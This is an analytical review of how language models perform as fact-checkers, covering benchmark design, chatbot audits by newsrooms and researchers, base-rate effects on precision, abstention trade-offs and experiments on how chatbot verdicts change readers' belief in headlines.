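Critics on the American right have long accused PolitiFact of favouring Democrats. The accusation can be about selection (it checks more false statements from one party and lets the other's go) or about rating (it judges similar statements differently). Unfair selection would distort the share of false claims attributed to each party in a test but leave the individual verdicts sound. Unfair rating would make some verdicts wrong, and a model with the same leaning would gain points for matching them.

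The evidence for unfair rating consists mostly of pairs of verdicts. For example, Trump's statement that there were "no guns whatsoever" at the Capitol riot was rated False, while Joe Biden's statement that vaccinated people cannot spread the coronavirus was rated Half True. But anyone can find a striking pair in an archive of 25,000 items, and these two statements are about very different facts. A fair test would have people rate many statements without knowing who made them.

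Fact-checkers have plenty of room for bias in choosing which statements to check. The *Post* listed 30,573 false or misleading statements by Trump, while PolitiFact rated 938 of his statements in total. *Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?* (2023) examined 35,014 statements that PolitiFact and Snopes checked between 2008 and 2023, and reported asymmetries in how the two pick up false statements that mention politicians. But the politicians mentioned may not have made the statements. A false rumour about a Democrat may well come from a Republican's supporters, so a gap in mentions could arise from biased fact-checkers or from the rumours in circulation.

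PolitiFact says it doesn't aim for equal numbers. Its journalists try to check both parties "without keeping count", and they look more often at the party in power and at people who repeatedly make misleading statements. They are not allowed to donate to campaigns or express political views in public. This answers the complaint that the numbers are unequal, but because PolitiFact doesn't keep count, it can't use its own figures to show that its choices are fair.

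Outside researchers have found little sign of a partisan effect. Markowitz and colleagues repeated their comparison for Biden's first 100 days as president, and the results did not fit the idea that ideology explains which statements get checked. Altuncu and colleagues summarise a study that combined 313 fact-checks by the Spanish organisation Newtral with interviews. The study attributes the patterns to journalists' case-by-case decisions rather than systematic bias.

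High agreement between fact-checkers rules out the theory that their ratings are arbitrary, but it doesn't rule out a shared leaning. If PolitiFact and the *Post* leaned the same way, they would also agree with each other. A model's agreement with PolitiFact doesn't rule out a shared leaning either, particularly if the model tends to cite PolitiFact and sources with a similar audience.

### Claims that nobody can judge from the text

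Some verdicts are sound but impossible to reproduce, because the claim makes no sense without its context. Pelrine and colleagues had three people sort all 1,957 claims in LIAR-New into three groups:

- Possible: the claim is clear, or whatever is missing doesn't make it difficult to check.
- Hard: important context is missing, but someone might still work out what the claim refers to.
- Impossible: nobody can recover the missing context, or there is no claim at all.

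One example of an Impossible statement is "The senator said the earth is flat", which could be about any senator in history. The table shows the scores of GPT-4 and RoBERTa, the small model trained on LIAR, on two labels.

| Group | Claims | GPT-4, accuracy | GPT-4, F1 | RoBERTa, accuracy | RoBERTa, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | 927 (47%) | 91.0% | 73.7% | 79.4% | 57.3% |
| Hard | 581 (30%) | 74.0% | 68.8% | 63.9% | 60.9% |
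| Impossible | 449 (23%) | 71.0% | 58.5% | 83.6% | 71.5% |

More than half of the claims lack important information, and GPT-4's accuracy is 17 points lower on the Hard claims than on the clear ones. Its overall accuracy of 81% therefore understates how well it does on clear claims. The F1 scores for the clear claims and the whole set differ by only five points, which suggests that the clear claims also include a larger share of false ones.

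GPT-4 scored 71% on Impossible claims, although a correct answer there can only be a guess. Most claims in LIAR-New are false, so guessing "false" is often right. When Pelrine and colleagues looked at GPT-4's correct answers on these claims, the model seemed to have been lucky, relied on general information, or assumed that the statement was about the United States. RoBERTa, which was trained on PolitiFact's older verdicts, evidently guessed even better.

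The labels are themselves a matter of judgement. In a first attempt with only two groups, two annotators disagreed on 72 of 200 claims (kappa 0.31). The final version added the Hard group and a third annotator. Even then, annotators split between Possible and Impossible on 342 claims, which they had to reconsider or discuss.

Older datasets have the same problem. GPT-4 declined to rate 69 of the 1,267 LIAR test statements in one run, and a researcher found that all 69 were impossible to judge from the text. They included the headline "On redistricting" and the statement "I said no to these big bank bailouts", whose truth depends on who is speaking. Adding the speaker and the date, which PolitiFact publishes with every claim, would make it possible to judge many statements like the second one.

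### A benchmark that states its conditions

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, a Japanese team (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) presents JSFactCheckBench, a test that states these conditions for every label. None of its 1,913 claims comes with a fact-checker's verdict. The researchers took 85 questions about misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media, collected answers from eleven language models, and split the answers into single claims.

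Each claim comes with the question it helps to answer, a reference date, and a fixed set of web pages. The pages come only from 1,397 approved domains, such as those of government bodies, newspapers and listed companies. The list leaves out two fact-checking sites whose articles might give away a verdict. Three professional annotators labelled each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information as of the reference date, and marked the passage they relied on. For example, one answer stated that calling an ambulance in Japan normally costs money, which the annotators labelled refuted as of 15 February 2026, based on a page explaining that the service is free.

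Of the 1,913 claims, 559 (29%) got the label "not enough information". A model that gives this answer can therefore be marked correct, unlike in a PolitiFact test.

Two other people relabelled 50 of the claims, and all three sets of labels matched on 94%. That is far better than the agreement between newsrooms, but the second pair received the passage the first annotators chose, so they did not have to search for evidence themselves. The rule for combining labels is also debatable. If one annotator found support for a claim and two found too little evidence, the claim counts as supported. This makes sense when two people have overlooked a page, but it also lets one person's misreading decide the label.

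The researchers tested four open Japanese models and two commercial ones, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, on the 1,738 claims that had one of the three labels. The models always received the claim and the reference date. The table gives macro F1 scores; random guessing would score about 0.31.

| Model | No evidence | The deciding passage | Up to ten candidate pages | The same pages, plus the question and full answer |
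|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Swallow | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-Swallow | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| LLM-jp-4 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Ja | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.69 |

Without evidence, even the commercial models were far from reliable judges. The six models performed fairly similarly when the prompt included the deciding passage, but their results differed more when they had to find it among several pages. A test that supplies only the right passage would therefore miss much of the difference between weak and strong models.

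Adding context made the open models much worse judges. When LLM-jp-4 was given the question and the full answer along with the deciding passage, it labeled 93% of the claims as supported, up from 54% without them. It seems to have treated the surrounding answer as evidence for the claim inside it. The commercial models' verdicts barely changed.

The answers to 46% of the questions can change over time, yet stating the reference date raised some scores and lowered others, by up to 0.063. The change was statistically significant for only three of the six models. A date makes a label well defined, but it is little help to a model that doesn't connect its knowledge with dates.

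All six models were also less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on side remarks. Claude Sonnet 5 was right on 67% of the direct answers and 77% of the side remarks when it could read the relevant page. The gap was significant for three models. Side remarks outnumbered direct answers by about 2.5 to 1, so the overall score mostly reflects the less important claims.

The benchmark can't replace a test on politicians' claims, because only three of its 85 questions are about politics, while 24 are about medicine and health. Its claims are also sentences from chatbot answers, which rarely mislead in the artful way that gets a claim rated Half True. Checking each claim from scratch cost about $7.50. At that price, relabelling the 6,137 PolitiFact claims in the test by DeVerna and colleagues would cost about $46,000, and political claims would probably take longer to check.

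## Audits of chatbots in public use

People who ask a chatbot about a claim mostly want to know whether something really happened, and the chatbot usually searches the web and replies in several paragraphs. Audits imitate this use. Researchers or journalists ask publicly available chatbots about current claims and grade their replies.

A program can score answers that are single labels, but in a chatbot audit a person has to decide whether a four-paragraph answer with a correct conclusion and a wrong date counts as right. Every audit has its own rule for this. Many audits also use only false claims, so a chatbot that rejected every claim would get a perfect score.

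In an early audit, PolitiFact asked the free version of ChatGPT two questions about each of 40 claims that the site had already rated (Abels, 2023, *Can ChatGPT fact-check?*). The chatbot, which had no search and a training cutoff of September 2021, gave PolitiFact's rating for half of the claims. For the rest, it made a mistake, reached a different conclusion or declined to answer.

ChatGPT got half of 40 claims right, well above the 26.6% that Buchholz got from GPT-3.5-turbo on LIAR. But with only 40 claims the margin of error is about 15 points, and several of them were easy hoaxes, such as the rumour that NASA is a film studio. PolitiFact had rated as Mostly True the claim that George Washington made his troops get smallpox vaccinations, because he ordered an older form of inoculation. ChatGPT rated it false because vaccines did not yet exist. It called an invented quotation attributed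 to Kamala Harris "categorically" false, but would not rate another attributed to the Republican congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene.

### Before and after a fact-check

In February 2026 Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began asking language models about claims just before publishing its articles on them, and again afterwards. The reporter on each article wrote a neutral question that a reader might ask. Full Fact put the questions to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4 and ChatGPT 5 through APIs, which let developers connect their own software to a model.

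Full Fact recorded 39 major errors in five months, 33 before the articles appeared and six after. One entry in its list can cover several models. Grok appears in 23 of the 33 earlier entries and ChatGPT in nine, but Full Fact may not have put every question to every model. It also does not report how many questions it asked, so readers cannot calculate an error rate.

In most tests with search, the models can find the published verdict. The first round of questions avoids this problem because Full Fact had not yet published its verdict. The second round puts the same questions to the same models after publication, so if a wrong answer becomes right and cites the new article, the article is the likely cause. However, the test had no comparison group of claims that nobody had checked, so some answers may have changed by chance or because of other news coverage.

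Several errors disappeared. Every model that had accepted a fake picture of a Ryanair cabin window now gave the right answer, as did those that had mistaken a Green Party campaign video for an election celebration. Grok and one Gemini model cited Full Fact when they rejected a false story about the commentator Katie Hopkins confronting Muslim MPs.

Five of the six later entries are repeated errors. Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro still accepted as real an AI-generated image of Earth from the Artemis II space mission, and Grok still accepted a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant. Gemini 3.1 Pro still called real footage of a 2020 market fire AI-generated. In the sixth entry, Grok made a new error. It had attributed an invented remark to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York. After the fact-check it dropped the remark but denied that he was the mayor.

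Pictures and videos account for 27 of the 33 earlier entries, so the results are weak evidence of how well chatbots judge politicians' statements. OpenAI objected that the prompts contained links to social media posts rather than the image files. A model that cannot open a post has to guess from the question, which would explain some of the errors but hardly excuse them. When asked about a video of a fire in Glasgow, ChatGPT named a street in Tel Aviv as the location and gave a date on which an Israeli news outlet had supposedly first posted the footage.

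OpenAI and Google also objected to the use of an API, because it does not reproduce the consumer app, which has its own instructions and search settings. Full Fact replied that it cannot tell which version people get in the apps. Google added that the Gemini models were out of date, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, part of its newest generation at the time, appears in seven of the earlier entries. Google also said that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims in a retest. But it ran the retest after Full Fact had contacted it, when articles debunking the claims were probably already online.

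### Ten false claims at a time

NewsGuard, which rates news websites, regularly audits chatbots (monthly in mid-2025, quarterly in 2026). Each round uses ten false claims spreading online. According to Dataconomy's *AI chatbots spread false info in 1 of 3 responses* (2025), the researchers put each claim to every chatbot in three ways: a neutral question, a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and a malicious prompt designed to get around the chatbot's safeguards. The malicious prompts, a third of the total, test whether a chatbot will help spread a falsehood rather than whether it can recognise one.

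A round with 11 chatbots produces 330 answers. In the January 2026 round of NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), the chatbots repeated the false claims more than 28% of the time. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares August 2025 with August 2024. The table also includes the June round, from NewsGuard (2025), and the July round, from NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025).

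| Round | Repeated the false claim | Declined to answer | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 49% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 40% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 25% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 35% |

The headline that false answers had nearly doubled is correct, but NewsGuard's monthly reports also counted refusals as failures, and by that measure the chatbots improved from 49% to 35%. They had gained web search and stopped refusing to answer. The year-on-year rise in false answers also depends on the month chosen. Comparing August 2024 with July 2025 would have shown a rise of only two points. Each report tested only ten claims, so a single claim that fools every chatbot adds ten points to the average.

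*As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026), a NewsGuard audit, found that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, against 24% for ten Western ones. Refusals also explain most of this gap, since the Chinese chatbots often declined to discuss topics that Beijing considers sensitive.

For its article *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American public radio network NPR worked with NewsGuard to turn 15 false narratives from Russia, China and Iran into 30 questions, half neutral and half leading. In July 2026 NewsGuard asked six chatbots with web access these questions. NPR's reporters then checked whether each answer opened with a correct answer or challenged the false premise, whether it accurately analysed the premise or the sources at any point, and whether it reached the right conclusion.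 An answer that met all three criteria was classed as a debunk, and one that met none was a complete failure. Any other answer was classed as "muddled", which also counted against the chatbot.

The chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time. One muddled case involved a claim that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. Meta AI attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which never published it, and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph of its answer that it had found no official confirmation.

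NPR also ran the questions through ordinary search engines, counting a page of results as a failure only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood uncritically. Even under this lenient rule, the search engines failed more often than the chatbots. The AI summaries above the search results failed more often than the links. Google's summaries failed least often and Bing's most often. Google objected that such queries are rare and that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context.

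### Ordinary questions from voters and readers

People also ask chatbots for practical information, such as how to register to vote. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, tested both uses for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation. In June 2026 they asked six models with web search 15 practical questions and five leading questions about false claims for each of ten American states. They asked every question in English and Spanish, which produced 2,400 answers. After another language model had flagged possible problems, seven analysts graded the practical answers against reference answers from official sources.

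No model endorsed the false claims in more than 4% of its answers to the English leading questions, or about two answers out of 50. Of the English answers to the practical questions, 29% were flawed. About 16% left out something a voter needs, 6% were outdated and 6% were wrong. In two answers, Meta's Muse Spark gave Election Day as 4 November 2026, a day late. The share of complete and accurate answers was 71% in English and 55% in Spanish. A chatbot can therefore reliably reject election rumours and still give voters poor instructions for taking part. Questions about the ten states are harder than average, because the researchers chose the states partly for recent changes in election rules.

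Forum AI, a startup that evaluates chatbots, put 3,136 questions on politics, the economy, health and other news to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok for *Introducing NewsBench*, published in May 2026. About 30% of the answers contained at least one verifiable factual error. The share was 9% for ChatGPT, 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok. On election questions, the share was nearly 36% overall and nearly 52% for Grok, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*.

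Some of these errors were serious. Gemini put the rise in health insurance premiums in Arkansas at 65% to 67%, when the approved average increase was about 22%. Others were smaller, such as share prices a few dollars off or market dates wrong by a day.

Forum AI used language models as graders and adjusted them until they agreed with a panel of experts 86% of the time. If the graders were wrong in the other 14% of cases, and equally likely to misjudge good and bad answers, they would have flagged about 14% of flawless answers. They flagged only 9% of ChatGPT's answers, so either they agree with the experts more often on facts than on bias and sources, or they miss errors more often than they flag errors that aren't there.

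Journalists in 18 countries graded more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity for *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a 2025 study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. According to a BBC/EBU toolkit, 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue, meaning something that could materially mislead the user.

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, Full Fact staff put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and graded the answers by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Repeating the questions can reveal whether a chatbot's answers change over time, which the single run by de la Fuente and colleagues could not, but it does not reduce the sampling error that comes from using only 22 questions.

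No model repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive questions on subjects such as voter ID and asylum support, but several gave outdated figures as current or presented a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. In a handful of cases a model was clearly inconsistent from one answer to the next, and one abandoned a coherent answer altogether.

### The same day's news

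Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested whether chatbots can find facts that are only hours old. On each of 14 days in February 2026, they had Gemini 3 Flash write 150 five-option multiple-choice questions from that day's BBC articles in six languages, for a total of 2,100. The questions were about details such as the host city of a round of peace talks.

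| Model | Correct, with web search |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% |

These scores are high partly because the questions came with answer options. When the researchers ran the questions both ways on one day in April, accuracy fell from 87% with options to about 71% without them. Readers ask questions without giving options, so the lower figure is more realistic.

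Small errors in the question reduced accuracy far more. When the researchers altered a detail so that the question rested on a false premise, accuracy fell from 88–96% to 19–70%. The most vulnerable model accepted the false detail 64% of the time. The model that spotted the most false premises (80%) ranked second in accuracy on these questions. The most accurate model spotted only 59% but was better at finding the right fact anyway.

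The score measures agreement with one BBC article. A BBC Hindi report gave Indians' share of the world's merchant sailors as 7%, while English-language sources put it at 10% to 12%. A model that relied on the English sources was marked wrong, although its answer was defensible. Models often used English sources in place of Hindi ones, and their accuracy in Hindi was 79%, compared with 89% to 91% in the other languages. For Hindi questions, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet.

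### When models disagree with each other

Lenz, a company that runs a fact-checking service, compared models' labels without judging which were correct. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Jordanov (2026) had five models label 1,000 recent claims that Lenz users had submitted as True, Mostly True, Misleading or False. The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3 Pro with and without search, and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. On 672 claims, at least one model gave a different label from the others.

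Only one label can be correct, so disagreement sets a ceiling on accuracy. All five models agreed on 328 claims, four on 224 and three on 316, while on the other 132 at most two agreed. Suppose that the most popular label was always the right one. The average accuracy of the five models would then be

(5 × 328 + 4 × 224 + 3 × 316 + 2 × 132) ÷ 5,000 ≈ 75%

The average cannot be higher than that, but it could be much lower, because all five models may share the same mistake. One model could also have been right every time while the others were wrong. The figures therefore can't be used to rank the models or to tell whether the average is 75% or 40%.

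The first version of the study exaggerated the problem. Three of the five models had no search, and none could answer that it did not know. In the Hacker News discussion *Disagreement among frontier LLMs on real-world fact-checks*, one reader cited the claim that Ukraine had carried out a drone attack on Moscow on 18 May 2026. A model without search could only guess whether this was true, and the answers split between true and false.

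Jordanov, Yordanov and Jordanova (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, repeated the test that summer with newer models, gave all five access to search, and defined the five labels. The models still disagreed on 63% of 997 claims, so their average accuracy could be at most about 77%. One model answered True and another False on only 3% of the claims, compared with 21% in the first version. On 77% of the claims, the five models' labels were within one step of each other. Claude Fable 5 returned no valid answer in 145 cases, so an older Claude model supplied most of those labels.

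The models' confidence was a poor guide for anyone using a single chatbot, because they rated it 9 or 10 out of 10 for 76% of their answers. Comparing several models was more informative. When all five rated their confidence at least 9, their labels were two or more steps apart on only 3% of the claims.

Jordanov is Lenz's chief executive, and the company benefits from the finding that one model is not enough because it sells an alternative. However, Lenz left its own verdicts out of the comparison and published the models' labels for every claim, so others can check the counts. It has not yet had people label the claims, so the accuracy of the models and of Lenz is still unknown.

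### Why the error rates differ

| Audit | What counts as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| De la Fuente and colleagues, leading questions | Endorsing the false claim | At most 4% for any model |
| Suzgun and colleagues, multiple choice | Choosing the wrong option | 12% |
| NPR | Anything short of a clear debunk | About 25% |
| De la Fuente and colleagues, practical questions | An incomplete, outdated or wrong answer | 29% |
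| Suzgun and colleagues, no options | An answer that does not match the BBC's | About 29% |
| Forum AI, elections | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
| EBU | A significant issue of any kind | 45% |
| Forum AI, elections | An error, bias or a poor source | 90% |

Much of this range comes from the definition of failure. NPR judged the gist of an answer and did not check every sentence, while a single wrong date was enough for Forum AI. That rule also penalises long answers. If an answer contains *k* statements and each is wrong with probability *e*, independently of the others, then

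share of answers with at least one error = 1 − (1 − e)^k

If 2% of statements are wrong, about 10% of answers with five statements contain an error, and about 33% of answers with 20 statements do. Two chatbots with the same error rate per statement could therefore get very different scores because one gives longer answers.

The type of question also changes which chatbot looks best. ChatGPT ranked first and Gemini second both in Forum AI's audit and on the practical voting questions, with Claude and Grok far behind. In the multiple-choice test on BBC news, Grok 4 came second and GPT-5 second to last. In NewsGuard's August 2025 round, Claude repeated falsehoods least often, in 10% of its answers, compared with 40% for ChatGPT (Euronews, 2025). These audits tested different skills as well as different model versions. A chatbot that is good at refusing to endorse rumours may get details wrong,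 and vice versa.

### Agreement with the label tests

The audits support DeVerna and colleagues' view that access to information matters more than reasoning. Suzgun and colleagues attributed 71.5% of errors to searches that found nothing useful or the wrong source. Without search, accuracy fell by 31 to 46 points. Some of Full Fact's corrections came from fact-checkers' published articles, as did GPT-4o's large gain with web search. NewsGuard already had fact-checks for every narrative in NPR's test, so some successful debunks may have relied on articles already online.

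Models are also good at rejecting false claims in both kinds of test. GPT-5.4 did much worse on PolitiFact's true claims, a weakness that an audit with only false claims cannot detect.

Claims in the middle of the scale are also hard to rate in both. In the second Lenz study, all five models agreed in about half of the cases where a majority chose True or False, but in only 5% to 11% of cases where the majority chose Mostly True, Mixed or Mostly False.

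## False alarms, abstention and effects on readers

Most of the audits used claims that somebody had already picked out as doubtful. Software that checked everything people say or post would process mostly true statements, so most of its warnings could be wrong even if it had done well on a benchmark.

### When most statements are true

On a balanced test of 500 false and 500 true claims, a detector that is right on 70% of each flags 350 false claims and 150 true ones. Its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is 350 ÷ 500, or 70%.

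If the same detector judges 1,000 statements, of which 50 are false, it flags 35 of the false ones and 285 of the 950 true ones. Only 35 of its 320 flags, or 11%, are correct, and it misses 15 false statements. Its error rates are the same as before, but with 19 true statements for every false one, its mistakes on true statements far outnumber its correct flags.

Let *r* be the detector's recall on false claims, *s* its specificity (the share of true claims that it leaves alone) and *b* the base rate, which is the share of false claims among everything it sees. Then

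precision = r × b ÷ (r × b + (1 − s) × (1 − b))

Precision reaches 50% when false alarms are as common as correct flags, which means that

1 − s = r × b ÷ (1 − b) = 0.7 × 0.05 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.037

The detector would need a specificity of about 96%, so its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 30% to under 4%. Better recall would hardly help, because even if the detector caught all 50 false statements, its precision would be 15% if it still flagged 285 true ones.

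The table gives the precision of three detectors at different base rates. The middle detector has the recall and specificity that Chuai and colleagues measured for GPT-5.4 without search.

| Share of statements that are false | Right on 70% of false and 70% of true | GPT-5.4: 91% of false, 66% of true | Right on 70% of false and 96.3% of true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91% (as in the GPT-5.4 test) | 96% | 96% | Over 99% |
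| 50% | 70% | 73% | 95% |
| 10% | 21% | 23% | 68% |
| 5% | 11% | 12% | 50% |
| 1% | 2% | 3% | 16% |

The 5% figure is only an illustration, because nobody knows what share of statements in ordinary political speech are false. GPT-5.4 should raise fewer false alarms on routine remarks than on the true claims that fact-checkers pick, but no test built from PolitiFact's archive can measure how many fewer.

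### Letting the model decline

A model can avoid some errors by declining to judge claims it is unsure about. Its results then need two numbers:

coverage = claims answered ÷ all claims

accuracy on answered claims = correct answers ÷ claims answered

Multiplying a model's accuracy on the claims it answers by the share of claims it answers gives the share of all claims it got right. Accuracy on answered claims alone can overstate how well a model does if it often declines to answer, and GPT-4o declined on 43% of the claims in the 30-language test.

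Pelrine and colleagues measured the trade-off with GPT-4. The model sometimes answered 0.5 when the prompt allowed only 0 for false or 1 for true, so in a second prompt they told it to answer 0.5 if it was uncertain or if the statement lacked context. The table groups claims by the researchers' own ratings of whether anyone could judge the claim from its text.

| Claims | Accuracy when GPT-4 had to choose | Share declined with the second prompt | Accuracy on the rest |
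|---|---|---|---|
| LIAR-New, Possible | 91.0% | 27% | 94.4% |
| LIAR-New, Hard | 74.0% | 61% | 86.5% |
| LIAR-New, Impossible | 71.0% | 68% | 91.4% |
| LIAR-New, all | 81.2% | 47% | 92.3% |
| LIAR | 66.5% | 72% | 82.2% |

When GPT-4 declined to judge a claim, it was usually right to do so. But it still gave a verdict on about 140 claims that nobody could judge, and its 91.4% score on those probably reflects how many of them were false.

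On LIAR-New, wrong answers fell from roughly 360 to 80, but right answers fell by about 620. These figures imply that GPT-4 would have been right on about 69% of the 906 claims it declined, assuming that its other answers stayed the same. Whether it should have declined them depends on the cost of a mistake. If a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs *c* and declining is worth 0, a model with a probability *p* of being right should answer when

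p > c ÷ (1 + c)

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the model should answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm, that threshold rises to 75%. Declining those 906 claims is therefore better than answering them only if a wrong answer does more than about 2.2 times as much harm as a right one does good. Pelrine and colleagues think errors can indeed do much more harm in this field, because people may accept a wrong verdict when they would otherwise have looked at the sources.

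The wording of a prompt changes how often a model declines to rate a claim, even when the prompt doesn't mention declining. On the French translation of LIAR-New, GPT-4 refused to rate 107 claims when the prompt asked for a score from 0 to 100, and fewer than ten when it asked for 0 or 1. Of those 107 claims, 92 were labelled Hard or Impossible, so the refusals were mostly sensible.

### Do models decline when they should?

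In the PolitiFact test by DeVerna and colleagues, the models typically answered "not enough information" on fewer than 10% of claims when the prompt included summaries of PolitiFact's articles. To judge these refusals, the researchers assumed that a model had enough information only if the prompt included the summary about the tested claim. By this standard, the models often declined when they had enough information and gave a rating when they did not.

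This result is partly another effect of the base rate, because the right summary was missing for only about 3% of claims. If a model declines 10% of the time, at most three in ten of its refusals can be correct. It is also debatable whether a model should decline whenever the right summary is missing, since it may know the answer from its training or work it out from a summary about a similar claim. More encouragingly, the models declined almost twice as often on Pants on Fire claims, for which the search had failed to find the right summary more often than for other claims.

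Newer models have not uniformly learned to admit ignorance. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a test in which a company that compares AI models asks them factual questions about business, law, health, science, software and the humanities. The company's "hallucination rate" is

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted)

so it shows how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. The rate is 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but the other scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 imply a rate of about 57%.

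A high rate does not mean that a model knows little. Claude Fable 5.2 gave more correct answers on this test than any other model. It answered 79% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 67, which is roughly the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It was therefore wrong on about 12% and gave a partial answer or none on the other 9%, so its rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not get right, was about 57% (12 ÷ 21). LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model that presumably declines most questions, has one of the lowest rates, 8%.

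These figures are for general facts and are not error rates on political claims. A guess at a date or a legal provision will almost certainly be marked wrong, but a guess at whether a claim is true or false is right about half the time. A two-way fact-checking test therefore rewards guessing unless researchers subtract points for errors, and most of the tests on PolitiFact claims do not subtract them.

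### What a chatbot's verdict does to belief

The value of abstaining also depends on how readers react to an answer of "unsure". DeVerna, Yan and colleagues tested this in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023; published in PNAS in 2024). They showed a representative sample of 2,159 Americans the same 40 real political headlines. Half were true, and equal numbers favoured Democrats and Republicans. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it.

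Within each group, the researchers randomly assigned people to see only the headlines, headlines with fact-checks by people, headlines with a ChatGPT fact-check (GPT-3.5, without search) below each one, or headlines with the option to click to see ChatGPT's fact-checks. The main measure was discernment, the share of true headlines that people believed minus the share of false headlines they believed.

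ChatGPT labeled 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. Of the 20 true headlines, it labeled three true and four false, and was unsure about 13. Its accuracy would have been 90% in a test that used only the false headlines.

Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 percentage points. ChatGPT's lowered it by 4.5 points when people had to see them, a change small enough to be due to chance, and made practically no difference when they were optional. The average conceals two harmful effects:

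- Belief in the true headlines that ChatGPT had wrongly called false fell by 12.75 points.
- Belief in the false headlines that ChatGPT was unsure about rose by 9.12 points.

Both effects were statistically significant, but the first comes from only four headlines and the second from only two, so their sizes could be quite different for other news. The second effect may be related to the wording of ChatGPT's unsure replies. They often began with a statement that the event was possible, and the statement that ChatGPT had no information came only after that. A reader could easily take this as mild support.

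People who clicked to see the fact-checks were 29 points more likely than those who did not to believe false headlines that ChatGPT had correctly called false. Because participants chose whether to click, this gap probably reflects differences between the two groups more than an effect of the fact-checks.

Human fact-checks raised belief in true headlines by almost 16 points but hardly changed belief in false ones. Similarly, Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, combined the results of many experiments and found that people are better at rejecting false news than at accepting true news. Readers therefore need the most help with true claims, and language models tend to be weakest on these.

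### A newer chatbot with search

He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, found clear benefits. They built two versions of a chatbot on GPT-5.1 with live web search. One searched only left-leaning news sites and the other only right-leaning ones, and the researchers instructed each version to reflect the political views of its sites. Both had to begin their answers with True, False or Unverifiable and cite fact-checkers such as Snopes where possible.

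The 705 American participants each rated their trust in eight recent political headlines from 1 to 5, talked to a chatbot about each one, and rated it again. In the first study, 412 people used one version of the chatbot for four headlines and the other version for the rest. In the second, 293 people chose one version for all eight. The chatbots correctly labelled 85% to 91% of false headlines and 80% to 91% of true ones, depending on the version and the study. The table shows the average change in trust.

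| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |

People followed wrong verdicts on true headlines about as strongly as correct verdicts. An "unverifiable" verdict mostly lowered trust in both true and false headlines, although the change was not always statistically significant. In the ChatGPT experiment, uncertainty had made false headlines more believable. Declining to judge therefore affects belief, and whether it raises or lowers belief seems to depend on the chatbot's wording.

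Trust in false headlines fell by about the same amount whether or not participants saw the chatbot as politically close to them. In the first study, trust in true headlines rose less when the headline suited the other side and the chatbot also seemed politically distant. When given a choice, 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning version of the chatbot and 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one.

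The researchers suggest that their results differ from those of the earlier experiment because their chatbot was built for fact-checking and could search, the headlines were all recent, and people could hold a conversation with it. Accuracy alone could explain much of the difference. Based on the earlier experiment's figures, a chatbot that gives only true-or-false verdicts raises average trust in true headlines if it is right slightly more than half the time. GPT-5.1 easily exceeded that rate. When the older ChatGPT gave a verdict on a true headline, it was right three times and wrong four times.

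The design may overstate the chatbot's benefit. Everyone rated the headlines first without a chatbot and then with one, and no comparison group rated them twice without help. Some people may have changed their ratings because that seemed to be the point of the exercise. Many of the headlines also came from fact-checking sites, so the chatbot could often find a published verdict.

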